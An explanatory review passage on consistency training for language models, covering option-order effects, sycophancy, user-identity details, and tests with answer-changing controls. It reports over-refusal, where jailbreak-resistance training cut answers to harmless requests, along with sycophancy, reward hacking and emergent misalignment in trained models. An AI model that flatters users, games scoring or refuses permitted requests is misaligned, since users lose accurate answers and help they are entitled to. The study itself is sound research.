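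The largest recent effects of order come from decision models, which choose from a list in a single pass without writing out reasoning. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order tested. By this standard, ten models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On a task of identifying what a user wants, OpenAI's decision model kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 44.2% with 151.

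Part of the drop from 97.8% to 44.2% comes from testing more orders, because the number of orders tested equals the number of options. A model that was right 99.5% of the time in each order, with independent errors, would be right in all 4 orders for 98% of questions and in all 151 for about 47%. Real errors cluster on hard questions, so this calculation doesn't rule out an effect of order. But we can't conclude from the drop that longer lists make the model more sensitive to each shuffle.

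Liu and colleagues found that shuffling the options during training cut the average loss only slightly, from 10.4 points to 9.8. Making the model read each option separately eliminated the loss and left average accuracy at 67.9%. But a model that can't tell which option came first would need each option labeled to understand "Both A and B".

### Edits that make a prompt harder

The order of a set of premises doesn't change which conclusions follow from them, but it can make those conclusions harder to find. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models facts and rules about invented properties, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked for a proof. On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules came in the order the proof used them, and 76 to 84.5% of the time in other orders. PaLM 2-L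 fell from 88% to 57.5% when the rules came in reverse.

Chen and colleagues also reordered sentences in school mathematics problems. They left out problems where every other order would change the answer, as happens when the sentences narrate a chain of events. In one problem they kept, the answer depends on a short phrase. Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The reordered version then adds that he lost 10 bills "while getting home". That phrase puts the loss before the spending, so he ends up with 240 bills. The model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got 290, which would have been right if the sentence had said only "He lost 10 bills".

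GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on these 220 problems fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. Chen and colleagues chose the new orders by trying different ones until a model failed, so the drop overstates the effect of a typical reordering.

Newer reasoning models still depend on order to some extent, and the original order isn't always the easier one. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), reordering the conditions significantly affected accuracy on every family of logic puzzles. Shuffling improved accuracy on one family, perhaps because the original order put related conditions together in a misleading pattern. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found similarly mixed results in older models. On one type of inference, putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B from 0% to about 80% but made GPT-4 Turbo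 worse.

The order of worked examples in a prompt can matter just as much. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Yao Lu and others that reordering the examples could move a model from near the best results of the time down to chance. If each example stands alone, reordering them changes the prompt's difficulty but not its meaning. If the examples are a customer's messages over several months, the latest one may replace the earlier ones, in which case shuffling them changes the meaning.

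Invariance training is appropriate only for edits that preserve a prompt's meaning. If an edit only makes a problem harder, the old answer is still right and training can reduce the model's mistakes, but if it changes the meaning, the old answer may be wrong. Both kinds of edit can lower accuracy, so a trainer can't distinguish them from the drop alone. For a formal deduction, a program can check that the conclusion still follows. For a word problem, someone who hasn't seen the original can solve the new version carefully and compare the result with the old answer.

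Even when two prompts are equivalent, a loss that pulls their outputs toward each other can make the model worse on the easier version as well as better on the harder one. Training both outputs toward a verified correct answer avoids this, and the trainer doesn't have to guess which order is easier.

Invariance training should require a model to reach the same conclusion when premises are reordered, but not to reason the same way, since a different order may suit a different route to the same proof. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that models can solve reordered problems correctly while their internal activations still reflect the order. Forcing those activations to match would penalise a model that already gives the right answer.

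## When a model should ignore what users say about themselves

Reordering a set of premises adds no information to a prompt, but a user who writes "I think the answer is B" or mentions her age, job or religion tells the model something new. Trainers often still want the model to respond as it would have without that information. They may be right, but the two prompts differ in meaning, so their reason is a view about how the model should behave.

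### Invariance as a policy choice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Pres and colleagues treat it as a failure of invariance. Their relation R covers prompts that are "semantically equivalent but differ in revealed user preference", and S requires the responses to those prompts to be semantically equivalent too.

"What is the capital of Australia?" and "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" differ in meaning, since only the second says what the user believes. A trainer who treats them as equivalent under R has decided that the answer shouldn't depend on that belief. Calling the prompts "semantically equivalent" hides this decision, because it makes R sound like a fact about language that a linguist or a model judge could check. People are then less likely to ask whether the decision is a good one or how much of the response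 it should cover.

The wording of R also covers too much, because "I'd like a short answer" reveals a preference that a model should follow. A clearer version would specify the information that differs between prompts and the part of the response that must not depend on it. For the question about Australia, the prompts differ only in the user's guess, and the model must name the same city in response to both.

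### A wrong guess and an appetite for risk

Africa and Mani print two of the pairs from their experiments. In one, the clean prompt is a request to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 with the Euclidean algorithm, a method of repeated division. In the wrapped prompt, the user says that dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, concludes that the answer is 14, and asks if this is right. The division is correct, but the user stopped too early. Dividing 21 by 14 leaves a remainder of 7, and 7 divides 14 exactly, so the answer is 7.

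Both users need the number 7, but the rest of the response should differ. A good reply tells the second user that 14 is wrong and that he has to keep dividing. A reply copied from the clean prompt would list the steps and end with 7, without saying where he went wrong. The two prompts can be treated as equivalent if the loss compares only the final number, but not if it compares whole responses. The rate matching of Imran and colleagues would also allow the correction, because it would constrain only how often the model agrees with wrong guesses.

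The other clean prompt comes from someone with a small emergency fund, who asks whether to do anything with it or leave it in a savings account. The wrapped prompt adds "I'm willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns." Africa and Mani treat both additions as cues that bias the model. That reasonably describes the wrong guess, but arguably not the remark about risk, which a good financial adviser would use. The adviser might still say that emergency money should stay in the savings account, then explain why and suggest taking risks with other savings. If the question were about a pension, the remark could change the main recommendation. A model trained to ignore it would give a cautious saver and a bold one the same advice.

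### Training models to ignore a suggested answer

The best evidence for this kind of training comes from multiple-choice questions with known answers. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts in which the user suggests an answer. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pointed to it. This figure fell from 23% to 3% on new tasks. Training the model instead on its own answers to ordinary prompts, without any cues, reduced it only to 16%.

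The training also reduced the average effect of eight kinds of cue it hadn't included, from 43% to 27%. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time, down from 50%. The effect of a flawed argument for a wrong option fell only from 67% to 59%. A sound argument should change the answer, so the model has to evaluate arguments and can't just ignore them as it can a bare guess.

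Learning to ignore users' opinions didn't make the model less sensitive to wording. Chua and colleagues gave it ten rewordings of each question and measured the spread of its answers, which was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after. Instruction-following scores held up, but accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where the model has to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a misspelled sentence exactly. The drop suggests the model had begun to disregard users' text even when the task depended on it.

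Irpan and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is its MMLU accuracy when the user suggested no answer.

| Model | Before training | Bias-augmented consistency training | Activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
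| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

The four Gemma models got about 10 to 15 points better at avoiding the user's suggested wrong answer, with little change in accuracy, while Gemini had less room to improve. None of them would reach 100% by ignoring the user, because a model that doesn't know the answer sometimes picks the suggested option by chance. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of its answers wrong and has three wrong options to choose from, so it would pick the suggested one about 13% of the time and avoid it about 87% of the time. When Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the clean prompt into this model during the test, it came close to that limit, avoiding the suggestion 86% of the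 time. Training produced less than half the improvement that copying the activations did.

In this test the user's suggestion is always wrong, so a model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether the models still accept correct suggestions.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's refusal, such as a role-play. On one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, bias-augmented training cut the success rate of these attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of 105 harmless requests that looked harmful, the share the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Every training example was a harmful request that the model had refused in its plain form, so the training set included no harmless requests for the model to answer. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some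 would fix this. Activation training changed both rates less. Attacks still succeeded 52.2% of the time, and the model answered 95.2% of the harmless requests.

### Good pairs with bad targets

Africa and Mani tested what happens when a model has a serious flaw before consistency training. They trained flaws into 108 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven consistency methods. In five of these methods, the model generates its own training answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts. The other two are the paired-prompt methods in the table below, which shows the average change in how often each flaw appeared, in percentage points.

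| Flaw | Rate before | Activation consistency training | Bias-augmented consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) | 76.1% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broadly harmful answers after training on risky financial advice) | 18.0% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation (relying on an irrelevant word to judge a review) | 40.3% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
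| Sycophancy (confirming a wrong greatest common divisor) | 77.6% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy rose in most runs under both methods, but the increase was statistically clear only for activation training. It fell in 2 of 20 runs under activation training and 7 of 20 under bias-augmented training.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan's results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers helps. The flawed models were already sycophantic, and their answers to clean prompts often contained the behaviour the training was supposed to remove.

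This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the printed pair well. The clean prompt about 56 and 21 contains no guess for a reply to agree with. Perhaps the flawed models praised and reassured the user regardless of the prompt, since Africa and Mani found that sycophantic outputs followed a rigid template of this kind.

If they are right, bad targets can make a model worse even when the trainer chooses suitable pairs. Irpan and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same kind of pairs but used old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before training. In the savings data, both versions of each prompt come with risky advice, such as putting an emergency fund into volatile investments, so matching one version to the other would leave that advice in place.

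The starting model also affected the results of the five methods that generate their own answers. They raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but changed it by an average of −0.2 points on the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani report this comparison for one model size and not for the two paired-prompt methods, so it is weak evidence that instruction tuning makes those methods safe.

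The large falls in the table also need caution. Models trained with the two paired-prompt methods averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A badly damaged model may exploit fewer loopholes because it can do less. However, the paper's MMLU averages by method are inconsistent with its averages by model, so the extent of the damage is unclear. In ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, the self-generated answers increased reward hacking by 23 points on average, so the improvement may not carry over to larger models.

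Africa and Mani measured the fall in emergent misalignment with 56 general questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. They didn't test whether the trained models could still adapt financial advice to a client, so we can't tell from their result whether ignoring a user's attitude to risk is a good idea.

### When a user's opinion is evidence

Suppose a question has two options and the model gives A a probability of 0.6. A user who is right 80% of the time on such questions says the answer is B. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, the model should now conclude:

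P(B | user says B) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

Ignoring this user would be a mistake. If the model had started with a probability of 0.99 on A, the same calculation would give B only about 0.04, so the model should keep its answer. If the user is right only half the time, the suggestion carries no information and the model shouldn't change its probabilities.

Real users often know something about what they ask, whereas the suggestions in Chua and colleagues' training set are random. A model trained only on such suggestions learns to treat an engineer's view of her own bridge as no more informative than a random guess.

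Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is an excess of a useful ability, revising an answer when the prompt supplies new information. They added wrong claims to exam questions and varied the source of the claims. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed a claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and they followed it more often the more accurate the source's stated record was. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't agreeing just to please the user.

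Models that adopted users' answers less often also adopted credible sources' answers less often. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus may have been more confident in its own answers, but that can't explain the results Shapira and colleagues got by changing the instructions given to a single model. System prompts warning against sycophancy reduced how often the models followed both users and credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated.

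Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar drawback when they trained small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the training lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers by 32.9 points. But it also lowered the rate at which the model corrected wrong initial answers when given a note with the relevant evidence, by 53.7 points. When the user presented the same note as his own view, the drop was 48.9 points.

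Training a model to resist pressure doesn't always make it worse at using evidence. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training improved both behaviours. Ma and colleagues also trained four models on a mix of examples, some where the user applies pressure and some where the user brings good evidence, and both behaviours improved in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Adding examples with good evidence can therefore reduce the damage, but the trainer has to check whether it did.

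A simpler check is to test cases where the user is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added the correct answer as a hesitant suggestion. Models trained with the paper's method accepted it between 64.8% and 79.6% of the time. A test with only wrong suggestions would have missed the cases where they rejected a correct one.

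### Identity, dialect and expertise

Pres and colleagues give a more useful formulation for personal details. They split a prompt into a background b, which reveals something about the user, and a query q. The trainer changes b to b′ while keeping the query and "all task-relevant aspects of the interaction" fixed. The model should then respond in much the same way to (b, q) and (b′, q). Whether a detail is relevant depends on the query, as these invented examples illustrate:

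| The user mentions | The answer shouldn't depend on it | The answer may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Her age | When did the Berlin Wall fall? | How much paracetamol can I take? |
| Her gender | How strong is my CV for this accounting job? | Which cancer screenings am I due? |
| Her religion | Is the argument in my essay valid? | What should I cook for the holiday? |
| That she is still learning English | Is this clause in my lease enforceable? | Can you explain this clause to me? |
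| That she is a nurse | What is the maximum safe dose of this drug? | How does this drug work? |

A child's dose of paracetamol differs from an adult's, so training a model to ignore age could cause an overdose. An employer who wants to treat applicants fairly would require the model to give the same rating when only the applicant's gender changes. But gender becomes relevant if an applicant asks the model how to respond to a sexist interview question.

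Some details that users give about themselves should change the wording of a response but not its facts. A nurse can follow technical terms that would confuse most patients, and someone learning English may need shorter sentences, but both should be given the same maximum dose for a drug or the same interpretation of a lease as anyone else. A loss that trains the model to reproduce whole responses would also remove these useful differences in wording. The trainer needs a loss that compares the facts and lets the reading level vary.

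Pres and colleagues require that responses "do not predictably differ" according to the user's background. A trainer can't check this with a single pair of responses, because they may differ by chance. But if the model tends to suggest salads to women and steaks to men over hundreds of requests for dinner ideas, it is relying on a stereotype.

Rewriting a passage in another dialect may also change its meaning. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite test passages in African American English. One example turns "They are walking too fast" into "They walking too fast". The facts are the same, so a model should draw the same conclusions from both. But the paper also lists habitual "be" among the features that mark a successful rewrite. In this dialect, "They be walking too fast" means that they usually walk too fast, which is a different claim.

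A trainer who doesn't know the dialect could easily pair the wrong versions. Chataigner and colleagues' automatic filter helps only partly, since about 17% of the dialect rewrites it accepted had failed the human check. Even when the versions are correctly matched, the trainer has to decide whether the model should reply in the user's dialect. Some users would welcome that and others would find it patronising, so it is safer to require only that the content stay the same.

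Assistants that remember their users carry personal details into every conversation, even when the details are irrelevant. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such assistants, tests whether they accept false statements related to a user's profile, confirm memories that aren't in their records, or always take the user's side in moral and social dilemmas. Remembering that a user loves cycling shouldn't make the assistant agree that he was right to shout at a driver, but it should affect the assistant's holiday suggestions.

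### Users with different values

When users want responses that reflect different values, complete invariance would impose one group's values on everyone. Pres and colleagues therefore propose separate rules within and between groups. Two users in the same group who ask the same thing should get responses that agree on the relevant content and satisfy their group's principles. Users in different groups should each get a response that satisfies their own group's principles. If the two groups' principles call for different behaviour on the prompt, neither response should satisfy the other group's principles.

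The last condition is too strong when principles differ but overlap. Suppose a vegetarian and a Muslim who eats halal food both ask for a dinner recipe. Only the Muslim's rules allow chicken, but a lentil stew satisfies both users. Read literally, the condition would penalise the stew for being acceptable to the other group. It would be enough for each response to satisfy the principles of the user who receives it.

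Pres and colleagues add that the user should supply the group or agree to its use, and that the model shouldn't infer it from protected attributes such as race or religion. Users called Mohammed and Martin who ask for a dinner recipe should therefore get the same range of suggestions until they say what they eat.

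## What a model learns from pairs that are not equivalent

A trainer who pairs "Suggest a recipe for dinner" with "Suggest a halal recipe for dinner" rewards the model for giving the same response to two different requests. This makes the model worse at handling that pair, and it may also teach the model to ignore every edit of the same kind in other prompts.

### The cost of one bad pair

Here are two prompts that call for a yes or a no:

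- "I posted a card on Monday. Will it arrive by Friday?"
- "I posted a card to Brazil on Monday. Will it arrive by Friday?"

Suppose "yes" is right for 90% of the people who send the first prompt and 20% of those who send the second. An ideal model would give "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the first prompt and 0.2 after the second. If a trainer treats the prompts as equivalent and penalises differences heavily enough, the model has to give "yes" the same probability, q, after both.

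The ordinary loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Its average for each prompt is:

First prompt: −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

Second prompt: −0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q)

If the two prompts are equally common, the average over both is −0.55 ln q − 0.45 ln(1 − q). This is lowest where its slope, −0.55/q + 0.45/(1 − q), is zero, so the best compromise is q = 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2.

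At q = 0.55 the average loss is 0.688. The ideal model has a loss of 0.325 on the first prompt and 0.500 on the second, which averages 0.413. The difference is 0.275 nats per prompt. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) This difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two correct distributions. It is also the amount of information that the words "to Brazil" carry about the answer, all of which the compromise loses. A model that always gives the more likely answer now answers "yes" to everyone and is right for 55% of users, compared with 85% for the ideal model.

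The cost is higher if the trainer uses the model's answer to the first prompt as the target for the second, as bias-augmented consistency training does. The probability of "yes" after the second prompt then rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and the model answers as if the user had never mentioned Brazil. The extra loss on that prompt is:

KL = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats

Under the compromise it was only 0.26. The first prompt loses nothing, so testing the model only on prompts without a destination would not reveal the problem.

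Real penalties are weaker than the one in this example. Suppose the trainer adds up the ordinary losses on the two prompts, then adds λ times the average of the two KL divergences between the model's outputs. The table shows where the probabilities settle:

| Training | "Yes" after the first prompt | "Yes" after the second prompt | Average extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairing | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
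| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Penalty with λ = 10 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Same probability for both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Second prompt copies the first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

With λ = 1, the model is less confident than it should be, but "no" is still its more likely answer about Brazil. That changes at about λ = 3. A tester who looks only at the model's top answer can therefore miss the damage done by a weak penalty.

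### From one pair to a kind of edit

Training on pairs that are not equivalent can affect a model's answers to other prompts, because every training step adjusts weights that the model also uses for those prompts. If many pairs add a destination to one prompt and the model is trained to give both prompts the same answer, it can lower its loss by becoming less sensitive to destinations in general. It may then give the wrong answer to "Do I need a customs form for a parcel to Brazil?", even though that question was never in the training set.

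Trainers can easily include non-equivalent pairs by accident. *AutoQA* (2020), a paper on training software to turn questions into database queries, cites a set of human paraphrases, 17% of which changed the query. It also notes that people often use "restaurants near me" and "restaurants close to my home" interchangeably, though the two need different searches when the user is away from home.

A model can learn the same lesson from pairs that really are equivalent. Suppose the trainer adds "to Brazil" only where it makes no difference, as in "My card to Brazil is 15 cm wide. How many inches is that?" The model could learn to ignore the destination only when it is irrelevant, or to ignore it always. Both rules give the same loss on these pairs, because the destination doesn't matter in any of them.

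To tell the two rules apart, a tester needs an answer-changing control, which is an edit that resembles the trained edits but changes the right answer. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested early chatbots with edits that should not change the reply and others that should, such as turning "install Ubuntu" into "uninstall Ubuntu". They scored how well one model's replies matched the technical actions in the correct reply to the original message. Negating the message should have lowered this score, but it rose from 5.94 to 6.06.

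Another model had to find an item that appeared in two chatbots' private lists. It looked robust to all the edits that had worked on the first model, and would have looked excellent if judged only by a consistency score. But when Niu and Bansal replaced everything in the messages except the names of people and things with random words, they found that the model had been ignoring everything but those names.

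### Early evidence from images

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much an image classifier can ignore. They built a network that can run backwards from its final layer to an image. That layer has one number for each category, which determine the classification, and many other numbers that don't affect it. They combined the category numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. A similar attack worked on an ordinary network.

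They then added a clue to pictures of handwritten digits, either a single pixel whose position identified the digit or a type of background texture matched to it. A standard network made no errors while the clue was reliable. Its error rate rose to 73.8% when they removed the pixel and to 87.8% when they paired textures with digits at random. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the ordinary classification loss, which doesn't require a network to learn a digit's shape if a pixel is enough. They hadn't trained for invariance, so their results show only that a network can lose sensitivity to important information while its accuracy looks perfect.

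*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers built to ignore small changes to an image. The designers of such a classifier choose a distance and require the same label for every image within that distance of the original. These images are like an equivalence set, but some of them should have a different label. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned an image of a 3 into a 5.

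Tramèr and colleagues used software to alter 100 digits by changing as few pixels as possible, then asked 40 people to label a mix of altered and original digits. For 55 of the 100, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. On the images that people read differently after the change, an ordinary network matched the human labels 80% of the time. Five robust models matched them only 27 to 58% of the time, though two of these, including the lowest scorer, were designed for a different kind of change.

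One model came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the right label on 87% of test images of digits if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model agreed with people on 63% of the 100 images that software had altered within this limit, and on 12% of the 50 that a researcher had altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the changes have turned the image into a different digit.

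Models trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often, and even models trained to withstand only small changes did worse than an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself. A trainer who accepts every pair of prompts above some similarity score faces much the same difficulty, as the questions about opening and closing a savings account show.

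### A test with certified edits

The image experiments needed people to decide whether an edit had changed the answer. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, chose a task where a proof or an exact algorithm can determine this.

Given a set of towns and the cost of building each possible road between them, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. A neural network has to label each possible road as in or out of the tree. Wherever roads form a loop, the tree leaves out the loop's most expensive road.

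Suppose the only road between towns A and B has length 8, so it must be in the minimum spanning tree. Now add towns C and D, joined by a road of length 2. If one new road joins A to C, the road from A to B is still the only way to reach B, so it stays in the tree and its label doesn't change. If a second new road joins B to D, and both new roads have length 1, the roads form a loop through all four towns. The road from A to B drops out of the tree because it is the longest in the loop.

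Dong and Qin used three edits based on these rules:

- Attaching a group of towns by one road, which can never change an existing label. This was the edit for invariance training.
- Attaching a group of towns by two roads, chosen so that exactly one existing road drops out of the tree. This was the answer-changing control most like the trained edit.
- Cutting the cost of an existing road so that it replaces another in the tree. This also changes the answer, but attaches nothing.

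The main model was a graph transformer with about 15 million parameters, trained on graphs of 16 towns. When Dong and Qin tested it on graphs of 64 towns and attached another 64 by one road, it wrongly changed at least one label on 53 to 66% of the graphs it had solved perfectly. Adding the towns without a connecting road had almost the same effect, so the model was reacting to the extra towns rather than to the road.

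They then compared ordinary training with several kinds of invariance training, using 16 towns with 16 more attached. The table shows averages over three training runs. "Unwanted changes" is the percentage of one-road attachments that changed any existing label. The last two columns show how often the network changed its prediction for a road whose correct label had changed.

| Training | Unwanted changes | Response to two-road attachment | Response to cost cut |
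|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Correct answers for both graphs, no penalty | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Correct answers for both, penalty with λ = 1 | 0.74% | 72.6% | 99.6% |
| Correct answers for both, penalty with λ = 10 | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Correct answers for the original only, penalty with λ = 1 | 0.84% | 73.9% | 99.6% |
| Correct answers for the original only, penalty with λ = 10 | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
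| Matching internal representations, λ = 1 | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |
| Matching internal representations, λ = 10 | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% |

Every method reduced the unwanted changes to between 0.52% and 2.02%, and accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed. But the response to two-road attachments fell to between 66.0% and 79.0%. When the network fails to respond, it keeps a road that no longer belongs in the tree.

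The response to cost cuts stayed near 99.5% and did not reveal the loss. For the third method listed after ordinary training in the table, an evaluator who used only that control would have seen the share of graphs that passed both tests rise from 97.0% to 98.9%. The evaluator would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

All the training pairs were sound, and some of the networks also learned from the correct answers to both graphs. Learning from those answers was enough to cut the response by 20.7 points. Verifying the answers keeps each training pair sound, but it doesn't stop a network from learning to ignore attachments in general.

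Whether the training helps overall depends on how often attachments matter. With correct answers for both graphs and λ = 10, training reduced unwanted changes by 2.35 points and responses by 28.7 points. If each unwanted change and each missed response counts as one error, the training increases total errors when more than about 8% of attachments are the two-road kind.

The damage was easier to see on larger graphs. With 64 towns and another 64 attached, invariance training made the model less accurate and less responsive to both controls. A different kind of network, which passes messages along the roads, became somewhat less responsive to attachments but gained little consistency.

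Dong and Qin also showed that the task doesn't require this trade-off. A graph divides into blocks, the largest pieces that stay connected if any one town is removed. A road's label depends only on its own block, so they ran the ordinarily trained network on each block separately. Attaching towns by one road leaves the existing blocks unchanged, while attaching them by two creates a larger block that includes the new towns. Unwanted changes fell to zero, and the response to two-road attachments was 98.1%. The same procedure raised the response of the invariance-trained networks by only 3 to 9 points, so most of their loss of response was due to their weights.

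The experiment used small networks that learned one task from synthetic graphs, so the results may not carry over to language models. Prompts don't split into independent blocks, and a language model has learned a great deal about which details matter before invariance training begins, which might protect it from pairs that are not equivalent. The controls also differ in more than whether they attach something. For example, the two-road attachments use unusually cheap connecting roads. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of control can reverse the conclusion about invariance training, but not which difference between the controls is responsible.

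For prompts, a tester can use both kinds of control. Some possible pairs are:

| Edit the model learns to ignore | Unrelated control | Control of the same form |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a user's wrong guess | Changing a number in the question | Adding a user's correct guess, with evidence |
| Replacing a word with a synonym | Adding a word limit | Replacing "open" with "close" |
| Reordering the premises of an argument | Deleting a premise | Reordering steps that must happen in sequence |

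### Evidence from language models

Few experiments train a language model on prompt pairs that are not equivalent and then test whether it still responds to edits of that kind. The closest results come from training on equivalent pairs or from training models to keep their answers when someone disagrees.

In two cases, models seem to have applied what they learned from bias-augmented training too broadly. The model from Chua and colleagues got worse at copying misspelled sentences, and the one from Irpan and colleagues refused more harmless requests.

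Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, ran an experiment closer to the graph test. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B argue about trivia questions. They then trained these two models, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B, only on examples where the right response was to resist the other speaker. In the test, the other speaker was wrong half the time and right half the time. The table shows how often each model ended up with the right answer:

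| Model | Other speaker wrong: before | After | Other speaker right: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.3% | 64.7% | 65.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 54.7% | 59.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5% | 50.7% | 61.5% | 13.7% |

The two smaller models became much better at resisting bad arguments but much worse at accepting good ones. The 70B result is harder to interpret, because after some training runs that model refused to answer questions at all. Adding examples in which the other speaker was right prevented most of the decline in accepting good arguments.

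*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* reports a similar problem. Models fine-tuned on an anti-sycophancy dataset accepted a user's hesitant but correct suggestion only 27.4 to 46.7% of the time. One of the models, LLaMA 2, accepted such suggestions 75.2% of the time when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step instead of fine-tuning it.

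The experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that this loss is common but uneven. After training only to resist pressure, three of the four models became worse at using evidence, each on three of four datasets. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, didn't learn to resist pressure. Some of the drops were small. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B corrected its mistakes 3.0 points less often when the user presented the evidence as his own view, and no less often when it came as a reference note.

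On a set of mathematics problems, the drops for the same model were 53.2 points for the user's view and 18.3 for the note. That difference fits the graph result, since the training had taught the model to resist users. But on the fact-checking dataset, the drop was slightly larger for the note, so the form of the evidence doesn't fully explain the difference. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviours, which may be why weakening one often weakens the other.

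The size of the loss may also depend on how the model answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) examines steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs instead of retraining it. Steering against sycophancy also made models less likely to correct themselves, and the strength of this effect depended on how much they could write before answering.

Other results show that a model can be both consistent and sensitive. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) trained language models on pairs of prompts constructed to have the same right answer. The prompts asked about cause and effect, such as whether an alarm is likely to ring, and the variants replaced names like "husband" and "alarm" with symbols like X₂ and X₃. Where the training worked, the models did better on the symbolic versions, and a simple classifier could recover more information about the original names from their activations. The models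 therefore didn't have to erase that information to close the gap between the two versions, though the classifier result doesn't prove that they use it.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared models that score how well a caption fits a picture. Some gave similar scores to paraphrases and clearly lower scores to captions with a changed meaning, while others did badly on both. These models hadn't been trained on mismatched pairs, so the comparison shows only that a model can do both well.

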